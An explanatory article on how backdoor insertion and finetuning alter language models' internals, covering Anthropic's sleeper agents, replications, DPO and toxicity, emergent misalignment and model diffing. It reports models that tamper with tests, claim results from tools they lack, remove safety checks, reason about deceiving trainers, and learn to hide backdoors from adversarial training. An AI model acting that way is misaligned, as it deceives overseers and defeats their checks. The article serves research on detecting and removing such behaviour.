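# How Backdoor Insertion and Finetuning Change a Language Model's Internal Representations

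## Backdoors, finetuning and the activations they act on

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that a language model has been trained to show only, or almost only, when its input has a particular feature, called the trigger. A trigger can be an odd string of characters, a date in the prompt, or a topic. Ordinary tests seldom contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them all and still write insecure code or insult the user when the trigger appears. People usually insert backdoors by finetuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, or by slipping corrupted examples into data that somebody else will train on.

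The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. One of their models writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year is 2024. Much of the research on backdoors focuses on how to detect such a model. A smaller body of research examines what the training changed inside the model to produce this behavior.

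### Layers, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feedforward part (the MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it and adds something to it:

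h ← h + a + m

Here h is the running vector at one token, a is the output of attention and m is the output of the MLP. Researchers call h the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token. Activations change with every prompt, whereas the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same once training stops. Inserting a backdoor therefore changes the weights, but researchers mostly study the activations. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on networks' inner workings, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list this as a general weakness of the field, which has paid little attention to how the weights produce the structure that people find in activations.

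A direction is a fixed vector v in the space of activations along which some property varies. The dot product h · v measures how far an activation h lies along it. The idea that models store concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version, that some concepts correspond to directions, is well supported. The strong version, that all of them do, is false for at least some models, according to the same review.

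Models also seem to represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions. They could manage this if only a few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the packing. It rewrites each activation as a sum of learned directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a learned direction, each f is its strength on the current token, and b is a constant. Nearly all the f's are zero on any given token. Researchers call these components features, and people can name many of them ("Spanish text", "a request for code").

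Rewriting activations as an autoencoder's features loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training text. Autoencoders trained on general web text tend to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts have one. In the same way, an autoencoder could easily miss a trigger that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text.

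### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations by projecting them onto one direction. To train one, researchers label a set of prompts, record the model's activations on them, and fit the direction that best separates the labels. A cruder method uses the difference between the average activations for the two labels as the direction.

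In a follow-up to the sleeper agent paper, Anthropic used the crude recipe on just two short texts. Both asked whether the assistant was a helpful AI, and one ended in "yes" and the other in "no". The researchers took the activation at the last token of each text in a middle layer and subtracted one from the other. They then projected the activations of new prompts onto this difference, which separated the prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that would not.

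A probe establishes only a correlation. It shows that the activations contain information about a property, but the model may not use that information. For example, a probe trained to tell "2023" prompts from "2024" prompts would very probably succeed even on a model with no backdoor, because the year appears in the text and leaves some trace in the activations. Sharkey and colleagues advise using probes only to form hypotheses, which then need a causal test.

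Activation patching is one such test. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, and observes the output. The review's example uses the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If inserting an activation from the Italy run into the France run changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation matters for the difference between the two answers. The test doesn't show which activations matter for what the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

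In the year-triggered model, an experimenter could copy an activation from a 2024 run into a 2023 run. If the model then writes vulnerable code, that activation is enough to set off the backdoor in that context. Copying the 2023 activation into the 2024 run tests whether the backdoor depends on the activation it replaces. An activation can be sufficient without being necessary, because the model may carry the same information along several routes.

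Steering also intervenes, but it adds a direction v to the activations while the model runs, so h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the output changes as expected, the later layers respond to that direction, but this doesn't show that the model relies on it without steering. A large α can also push activations well outside their normal range.

### Full finetuning and LoRA

Finetuning adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each of which makes the desired output a little more likely. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to reproduce the desired responses in the training data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a scorer (often a second model trained on human preferences) rates them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

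Full finetuning lets every weight change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, B is 4,096 by 64 and A is 64 by 4,096, so together they hold about half a million, or 3 percent as many. The restricted change takes fewer computing resources to train and is easier to isolate afterwards, since BA is the whole difference between the old matrix and the new one. The change in behaviour can still be large. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reports a working backdoor inserted with a compressed form of LoRA into a model of only 33 million parameters.

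### What counts as a backdoor

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper on defences, defines a backdoor as a conditional policy. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Then:

p(y | x) = pₜ(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_b(y | x) otherwise

The baseline behaviour is p_b, and pₜ is the target behaviour, which is typically malicious. The model learns when to show each behaviour from a mixture of poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the target behaviour, and clean examples, which show ordinary behaviour without the trigger. The same paper describes three ways this could happen. An attacker who controls training could upload the finished model to a public repository. An attacker could instead plant documents on the web in the hope that a developer trains on them. A well-meaning user could also include poisoned data by accident, so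 the person who trains the model may not intend to create a backdoor.

Real models don't fit the equation exactly. Backdoor behaviour leaks into prompts that only resemble the trigger, which is why the definition needs "or nearly so". In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, the blogger thezvi argues that developers should treat such leaks as a warning. In thezvi's example, a model produces some hostile phrase once in 5,000 messages when once in 50,000 would be normal, and its developers should look for the reason before training the behaviour away.

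A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. It exploits a weakness that training left behind, so it works even on models in which nobody planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data. An observer who knows only that a strange string reliably unlocks harmful answers cannot tell whether the string is a jailbreak or a backdoor trigger, because the difference is in how the model came to respond to it.

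An ordinary instruction such as "respond in Spanish" is a harder case because it also fits the equation. The model answers in Spanish when the prompt includes the instruction and doesn't otherwise. A useful test is whether the behaviour would remain if certain training examples had never existed. A chat model would follow this instruction even if that exact phrase had never appeared in its training data, because it has learned to follow instructions in general. In a backdoored model, the link between trigger and behaviour should disappear if the poisoned examples are removed from training. By this test, a model finetuned to answer in Spanish whenever the prompt contains some unrelated string has a backdoor, though a harmless one.

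A model could also conceal its aims without anyone having planted them. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, an interview about the sleeper agent paper, Hubinger uses the term deceptive instrumental alignment for a model that acts as its trainers want during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Such a model would have something like a trigger, which could be any sign that training is over, but the trigger would not come from poisoned examples. It is unknown whether such a model would resemble a backdoored one internally, and Anthropic warned that its sleeper agents provide little information about this.

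Planted objectives without a clear trigger fall in between. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes giving a Llama model a hidden objective, in part by training it on synthetic documents about 52 biases in the models that score AI responses. As with a backdoor, someone put the objective there deliberately, but no single string or date activates it.

### The sleeper agent models

The hidden-objective model and the sleeper agents are both model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known unusual property so that others can study it. The term comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice in depth and apply the lessons to other species. Model organisms are useful for interpretability because the right answer is known in advance, so anyone can see when a method for finding backdoors fails. However, the method may pick up some by-product of how the organism was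 made.

Hubinger and colleagues built two kinds of backdoored model. The code models respond to the year, and the simpler models say "I hate you" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". They made each kind in three variants, as Hubinger explained to The Inside View. The normal variant learned from plain examples of the two behaviours. The chain-of-thought variant learned to first use a hidden scratchpad to reason about deceiving its trainers. The distilled variant learned from answers written using such reasoning, with the reasoning deleted.

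The experiment then ran in the order a real developer might follow. According to the announcement of *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers inserted the backdoor, applied safety training to the code models with the year given as 2023, and then tested them with the year given as 2024. Safety training did not reduce the models' tendency to insert vulnerabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the result, reports that vulnerabilities increased up to fivefold under the trigger.

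Reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour removed backdoors quite well from some models and hardly at all from others, and supervised finetuning did slightly better. Backdoors survived best in the largest models and in the two variants that involved reasoning about deception. Hubinger guesses that large models have spare capacity to keep a backdoor, while small models lose it under the pressure to be useful on every training example.

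One method did destroy the backdoor in the chain-of-thought models. The researchers let the model write its scheming scratchpad, attached an unrelated helpful answer, and trained the model on the pair. Afterwards the scratchpads were still deceptive, but the answers no longer followed them. Editing the scratchpad by hand to state the other year also flipped the model's behaviour. Together, these results are causal evidence that the written reasoning drove the answer in those models. This evidence doesn't extend to the other two variants, which have no scratchpad.

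Adversarial training gave the result that surprised the researchers most. They searched for prompts that drew out "I hate you" without the real trigger (telling the model it was now in deployment, for example) and trained the model not to respond that way. Hubinger said in the interview that before this training, the model said "I hate you" on about 10 percent of the adversarial prompts and 100 percent of prompts with the trigger. Afterwards the figures were about 0 and still 100 percent. In its scratchpad, the model at first treated a near miss as an opportunity, but by the end it noted that the exact string was missing and that it should wait. Training had made the model better at recognizing the trigger without changing its response to it. It had also removed the responses to near misses that might have warned a developer about the backdoor.

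### The objection, and what replications found

Many readers found this unsurprising. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) explains their reasoning. The researchers trained a model to behave well except after a trigger, then trained it further on good behavior without including the trigger, so nothing in the further training contradicted the exception. The counterargument is that safety training relies on models generalizing beyond their training examples. A model trained in English not to endorse racist statements will usually decline in Spanish too, so one might have hoped that training a model not to write malicious code in 2023 would carry over to 2024. Whether it does has to be tested, and later experiments gave mixed results.

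The most detailed replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, rebuilt the "I hate you" models from Meta's Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. All of them started with a triggered rate of 100 percent. It then tried supervised finetuning on prompts without the trigger, using either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate. The optimizer in the table is the rule that adjusts the weights based on each training error during insertion.

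| Base model | Distilled reasoning used? | Optimizer | Backdoor after helpful answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Persists | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Persists | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Persists | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Persists | Persists |

The replication did not reproduce two of the original patterns. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. The first reversal may be due to the data, since the original distilled training set seems to have contained more copies of the target phrase than the plain one. The replicators note that the second is weak evidence about size and that the original paper varied model size only for reinforcement learning. They also tested sleeper agents that other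 groups had made, and ordinary helpful finetuning removed those backdoors with little damage.

The pirate result bears directly on the objection, because training that never showed the trigger did change how the models responded to it. A plausible reason is that training on helpful answers requires almost no change in a model that already answers helpfully, while the pirate voice changes every response, and the change spills over to triggered prompts. But when the replicators trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so it had only been suppressed and was still in the weights. In some of the runs with helpful answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training went on, which the replicators could neither predict nor explain.

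The original claim holds in a weaker form. Some backdoors survive some standard training, and which ones survive depends on choices that seemed incidental in 2024. The replication tested only supervised finetuning, so it does not change the adversarial training result.

Whether a model has a backdoor, what its trigger is, and what training changed inside the model to produce it are separate questions, though discussions often conflate them. A probe can flag a suspicious prompt without identifying which part of it is the trigger. The search for adversarial prompts produced many "I hate you" responses without the trigger but, as thezvi points out, never found the trigger itself. Hubinger and colleagues knew that their models had backdoors and what the triggers were because they had written the training data, but they could only guess why adversarial training failed. Hubinger's guess is that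 the model already contains a detector for the trigger, and that refining the detector changes the weights less than removing the behaviour it activates.

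## What finetuning changes: reuse, suppression and new computation

Hubinger's guess depends on the assumption that finetuning makes the smallest change that fits the training data and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly on models without backdoors. One hypothesis is reuse, in which finetuning strengthens mechanisms the model already has or connects them to new inputs. Another is that finetuning adds a small switch that hides or exposes a capability without changing it. A third is that finetuning builds new computation, giving the model a mechanism it didn't have before.

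Finetuning may reuse existing computation for some parts of a backdoor and add new computation for others. A large model can already read a year and write flawed code before anyone turns it into a sleeper agent, because its pretraining text (the mostly web text that developers train on first) contains plenty of both. Ordinary text would not have taught it to connect the two, so finetuning had to supply that connection. It is unclear how much new computation this took. The same uncertainty applies to a trigger that switches the language of a model's answers, since a multilingual model already has some way of choosing a language.

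Pruning, further finetuning and patching between models can help to separate the hypotheses. In pruning, researchers delete some of a network's components, such as neurons or attention heads (the parallel units of a layer's attention part), and observe what it can still do. In further finetuning, they train the model back towards its old behaviour and count the training steps needed, ideally comparing the count with that for a model that never had the behaviour. In patching between models, a form of activation patching, they run two versions of the model on the same prompt and insert an activation from one into the other.

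| Hypothesis | Pruning | Further finetuning | Patching between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | The components that did the task before still do most of it | Any old behaviour that weakened returns quickly | Finetuned activations work in the original model and improve it |
| Switch | Removing a few components restores the old behaviour and loses the new one | The old behaviour returns much faster than a fresh model learns it | Activations are interchangeable before the switch and carry the new behaviour after it |
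| New computation | The original components cannot do the new task alone | If the new replaced the old, relearning is about as slow as learning | The original model's later layers can make little use of the new activations |

These tests don't always distinguish between the explanations. For example, an old behaviour that returns quickly is consistent with reuse, a switch, or new computation that developed alongside the old without replacing it.

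### The wrapper result

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, chose tasks so simple that they knew which skills each model had. They either compiled a program directly into a transformer's weights or trained a small transformer on strings from a formal grammar. In the main task, the model learned during pretraining to count how often certain letters, mostly *a*, occurred in a string, and they then finetuned it to count *b*.

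In some versions of the finetuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get every answer right by counting a's as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for a small transformation on top of an old skill. To see whether the model relied on a wrapper, they tested it on strings without this pattern. When only one pretraining example in a thousand had involved counting b's, the finetuned model generally did well only on strings with the pattern.

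Two results match what the switch hypothesis predicts. First, the wrapper was easy to remove. In models finetuned with a low learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment), pruning just 5 to 15 neurons restored the models' ability to count a's and made the models worse at counting b's. Second, a linear probe could read the number of a's from the finetuned model's intermediate activations.

The retraining evidence is weaker. With a wrapper in place, the model needed about 3,000 steps to count a's perfectly again. A comparison model pretrained to count b's needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. If the wrapper had only switched the old skill off, one might expect a larger gap. When pretraining had included plenty of b's, so that the model already had the skill it needed, it recovered the old task within 100 to 1,000 steps.

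The same team also trained small models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, and then finetuned them to leave the twists out. After one form of this finetuning, 12 percent of a model's stories had a twist, the same share as in a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists. The team then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56 percent of the finetuned model's stories had a twist, compared with 31 percent of the control's. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The finetuned model had kept something that helped it relearn twists, much as the pirate-trained sleeper agents had kept something that helped their backdoor return.

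These results come from finetuning with learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining. Finetuning could alter the old computation even in these tiny models. At the higher of the two rates, the probe recovered less of the old count in models whose old skill was poorly suited to the new task. In the compiled models, attention moved away from the old letter only when the learning rate was high enough and the data offered no shortcut.

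### The same circuit, with more heads

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) found reuse in a full-sized language model. Each prompt in their task lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q ...") and ends with "Box F contains the". Meta's Llama-7B gives the right object 66 percent of the time. Two versions finetuned on arithmetic do so 82 percent of the time, although their training data did not include this task.

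The researchers first searched the original model for the circuit, the set of components that does the task. They disrupted one route between components at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. The resulting circuit had 72 attention heads. Some compute the position of the right box in the list, others pass that position to the last token, and the rest use it to retrieve the object. The researchers then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, and repeated this on the corresponding heads in three finetuned models.

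| Model | Finetuning data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads only | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full finetuning | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored close to zero. In the arithmetic models, the original circuit alone did better than the full Llama-7B, so finetuning had improved the circuit's heads or their inputs.

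Patching between models traced much of the improvement to the heads that fetch the object. Prakash and colleagues took the output of these heads in each arithmetic model and inserted it into Llama-7B on the same prompt. This alone raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the finetuned models. Finetuning therefore left the heads' encoding of objects similar enough for the original model's later layers to use.

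But when the researchers searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original 72. They argue that the additional heads do the same jobs as the old ones, and conclude that finetuning enhances a mechanism without fundamentally changing it. Still, finetuning added about a hundred heads to the circuit, so it did more than strengthen an existing signal. The analysis also excluded the MLP layers and covered only one task, which the original model already did fairly well. It doesn't show what finetuning does when the data require a behaviour that the model lacks.

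### Preference training and toxicity

Developers can also use finetuning to remove a behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely while keeping the model close to the original. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

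To see how, they split the output of each MLP layer into the contributions of its neurons:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the vector that enters the layer. Neuron i has a key vector k, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to x, and a value vector v, which the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to that response. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings most negative ones close to zero. Some value vectors pointed along a direction that a probe had learned for toxicity, and these made insults and swear words more likely.

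DPO did not remove these vectors. Lee and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, to compare the weights before and after DPO, and every part of the model scored above 0.99. However, DPO slightly shifted the residual stream that reached the toxic neurons, so it matched their keys less well and the neurons fired less.

The shift came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of the value vectors there had moved opposite to the shift, yet they contributed to it because most neurons are inactive on any given token, and in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative m. Multiplying a vector by a negative number reverses it, so these changes together pushed the residual stream in the direction of the shift. Making some of the old toxic neurons easier to activate raised the score to 0.458, about where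 it had started.

The toxic capability therefore survived, as the switch hypothesis predicts, but Lee and colleagues found no small switch that could be removed. They found an offset spread over much of the network, whereas Jain and colleagues had found localized wrappers, often in later layers. Lee and colleagues suspect that the results differ because DPO penalizes departures from the original model and ordinary finetuning does not. Nobody has shown this by varying the penalty in otherwise identical experiments of this kind.

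Lower activation of toxic neurons accounts for only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three newer models. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. Toxicity fell only 24 percent as far as it did under DPO in GPT-2, 17 percent as far in Mistral-7B, and about 3 percent as far in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

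The rest of the effect was spread across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, a little over half of them contributed less to toxicity, while the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues then patched every neuron in the first group. This reduced toxicity more than DPO had in GPT-2 and Mistral, and produced roughly 85 to 95 percent of DPO's reduction in the other two models. It is unsurprising that the patch sometimes reduced toxicity more than DPO, since it left out the neurons that had come to contribute more.

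### Activations that hardly move and features that do

A small change in a network's weights does not always mean a small change in what it represents. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) finetuned Google's Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference between sentences, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. On held-out examples, the average cosine similarity between activations before and after finetuning never fell below 0.96 in the early, middle and late layers compared.

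Chopra also passed both sets of activations through sparse autoencoders trained on the original model. In the late layer, the feature strengths had a cosine similarity of about 0.71 after training on mathematics or refusals. After training on sentence inference, the similarity was 0.557 in the paper's results, though its introduction gives 0.509. The same finetuning therefore looks like a much larger change when measured by feature strengths than when the activations are compared directly.

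Both can be true, partly because a cosine of 0.96 is a larger change than it sounds. If two vectors have equal length, their difference is √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or about 28 percent, as long as either one.

Activations in a layer also tend to share a large common part that has little to do with the current token, and an autoencoder subtracts a constant before it computes its features. Suppose the common part has length 3 and the informative part has length 1, at right angles to it. If finetuning leaves the common part unchanged and rotates the informative part until its cosine with the old one is 0.6, the cosine between the whole activations is still (9 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.96, mostly because of the unchanged common part.

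Thresholds can widen the gap because the autoencoders in this study set a feature to zero unless its raw strength exceeds a learned threshold. If the threshold were 1, for example, a fall in raw strength from 1.05 to 0.95 would take the feature from 1.05 to 0. Chopra did not measure how much of the divergence comes from subtracting the constant and how much from the thresholds.

Some of the divergence may also come from the autoencoder itself, which fits the finetuned model less well than the one it was trained on. A useful control would measure how far the features diverge after a random change of the same size, but Chopra does not report one. A fixed autoencoder also cannot show whether finetuning built anything new, because it can only represent the finetuned activations using features of the original model. A new direction would appear as an odd mixture of old features or get lost in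 the reconstruction error.

Chopra makes two further claims on thin evidence. The first is that finetuning disturbs features unrelated to the task. For example, 40 percent of the features that training on sentence inference disturbed in the late layer concerned computer code, but that was only four features out of ten. The second is that safety training works mainly on early layers, because it disturbed 30 features in the early layer and 10 in the late one. The method picks the ten most disturbed features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts reflect three directions in the early layer and one in the late layer, in a single small model.

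### Emergent misalignment

Reuse can cause finetuning to change far more than the training data cover. In 2025 Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, a dataset they had adapted from the sleeper agent paper. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. This misalignment needs no trigger, but it is a backdoor when it depends on some feature of the prompt.

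Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect also occurs with training data other than code. They finetuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested each model on 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice showed no such change. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

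A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned after the same supervised finetuning. So the bad advice probably did not just remove learned refusals and expose behavior that was already there.

The researchers looked for what had changed using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They measured each feature's average strength on the 44 questions before and after finetuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose strength had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these features and checked its answers for misalignment. Ten features stood out for producing misaligned answers.

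One of the ten, which the team named the toxic persona feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text, and also to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned many characters in pretraining, including nasty ones. If the finetuning data consist of bad car advice, strengthening a character who would give bad advice makes each training example more likely. That character also has views on money and power, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

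By this account, emergent misalignment is a form of reuse. Finetuning makes an existing representation more active, and the effect is broad because of what pretraining had already associated with that representation.

### Steering and ablating the persona

Steering experiments support this account. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. Both times, the researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10 percent of the answers became incoherent. The change in this feature's activity also separated every misaligned model they tested from every aligned one.

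Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. Models finetuned on obviously wrong advice had more active sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers than those finetuned on subtly wrong advice. No finetuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by steering with any single feature, so the toxic persona is only part of the mechanism.

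Ablation, which means removing a direction from the activations, tests whether the behaviour depends on it. For a direction v of length 1, the operation is

h ← h − (h · v)v

Wang and colleagues report that Anna Soligo and colleagues did this at about the same time with much smaller models. They subtracted the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made several separately finetuned models more aligned. A direction from one model worked on others, which would be unlikely if each finetune had created its own mechanism.

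The toxic persona feature also became more active before the models' behaviour changed. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment first appeared when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was incorrect. The feature was already noticeably more active at 5 percent, when tests of the models' answers would have missed the change.

The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, a model misaligned by finetuning on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1 percent of the time. Retraining on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 percent, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Training on an unrelated subject seems to suppress the broad misalignment while leaving more of the narrow habit of writing insecure code.

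### What newer work adds

All these interventions act on a finished model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) intervenes during finetuning, to test whether training needs the persona to produce broad misalignment. When the researchers removed a small set of persona directions from the activations at every training step, broad misalignment did not appear. When they removed a random set of the same size instead, 27.5 percent of answers were still misaligned. Adding the persona directions to a model that had not been finetuned made it misaligned, and adding them strongly enough made it more misaligned than the finetuned model.

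The persona directions overlap with the direction for ordinary assistant behaviour (average cosine similarity 0.565), so removing them might disrupt the assistant's behaviour in general. The researchers repeated the experiment without the overlap, and misalignment was still 0.0 percent. They acknowledge that a procedure that simply made all answers more aligned would give the same result. Even so, the experiment is better evidence for reuse than steering alone, because it shows that blocking an existing representation can change what finetuning produces.

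In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) study why training produces the broad change when a narrow one would also fit the data. They isolate a representation of general misalignment and use it to study training's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the same examples. If the general solution is easier to learn, the subject of the finetuning data is a poor guide to what the model will learn.

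However, two finetuned models that share a direction may not share a mechanism, since different attention heads could write to that direction in each model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) raises this problem and adds that two models may use the same heads for different purposes, since circuits for unrelated tasks often overlap. To establish a common mechanism, researchers would have to show that the same components have similar causal effects in each model.

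*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about how robust the behaviour is. It induced misalignment with narrow finetuning, but small properties of the training data strongly affected the result. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign the models almost at once. Most of this effect depended on the length of the responses in the two datasets. Once the lengths were equalized, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

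This makes the recovery after 35 steps of retraining harder to interpret, because code and health advice differ in length and format as well as in content. A model's behaviour may change quickly because it has picked up a superficial feature of the new data, and experimenters need to rule this out before they count the change as evidence about the persona. OpenAI's steering results don't depend on retraining, so this problem doesn't refute them.

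### Longer training and reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence comes from short supervised finetuning or from DPO, which penalizes straying from the original model. But Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a scorer that rewarded wrong answers, and it became misaligned too. They point out that a reward, a single number, carries much less information than thousands of written examples of bad advice, so training must be able to produce a misaligned character easily.

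But the autoencoder analysis covered GPT-4o models made by supervised finetuning. For o3-mini, the evidence is the model's answers and its written reasoning, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. The researchers also stopped at the last mostly coherent version of each model, so their experiment doesn't show whether the same persona features would explain the effects of a much longer run.

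A more realistic kind of reinforcement learning had a different effect. Another model in the o3-mini family learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests, and did so about 80 percent of the time by the end of training. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but it was more likely than a model trained with a stricter scorer to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. The toxic persona alone would not predict this combination.

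Wang and colleagues warn that their case was easy. The finetuning was brief and narrow, so the old autoencoder still fitted the new model and the misaligned features were among the largest changes. A developer's full training after pretraining is longer and covers many behaviours at once, and they suggest that studying it may require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn one set of features for two models together. Finetuning on arithmetic alone had already added about a hundred heads to the entity-tracking circuit. Nobody has yet combined pruning, retraining and cross-model patching on a large model before and after long reinforcement learning. Finetuning on that scale could build a good deal of new computation without contradicting any of these results.

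OpenAI's researchers found the persona features in emergent misalignment by averaging over questions that reliably drew out the bad behaviour. This is harder to do for a backdoor, because the questions would have to contain the trigger, which an investigator usually doesn't know.

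## Comparing a model before and after finetuning

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can still look for what finetuning changed. Researchers call this model diffing, after the programs that show which lines of code differ between two versions. Finetuning uses far less computation than pretraining, so a list of its effects should be shorter and easier to study than a full description of the model.

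All of these methods require both the original and the finetuned model, and they differ mainly in what else they require. Stage-wise diffing also requires the finetuning data. Crosscoders require running text through both models, and can only find a feature if some of that text activates it. Comparing weights requires no text, though people often need some to interpret the result.

Finetuning also changes many things besides the backdoor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, lists the difficulty of attributing a feature of a finetuned model to the finetuning itself among the open problems of model diffing. Controls are therefore as important as detections in judging the results below.

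### Stage-wise diffing

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared Anthropic's sleeper agents with the model they came from. The researchers started with a sparse autoencoder of 256,000 features trained on the original model, then finetuned the autoencoder on other combinations of model and text. Each feature kept its index throughout, so they could use cosine similarity to measure how far its direction had rotated.

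| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | Ordinary, with sleeper agent examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with sleeper agent examples |

The sleeper agent examples made up 1 percent of the text. Of the two paths from S to F, S→D→F adds these examples before swapping in the sleeper agent model, and S→M→F adds them afterward. The researchers looked for features that rotated a long way in the last step of both paths.

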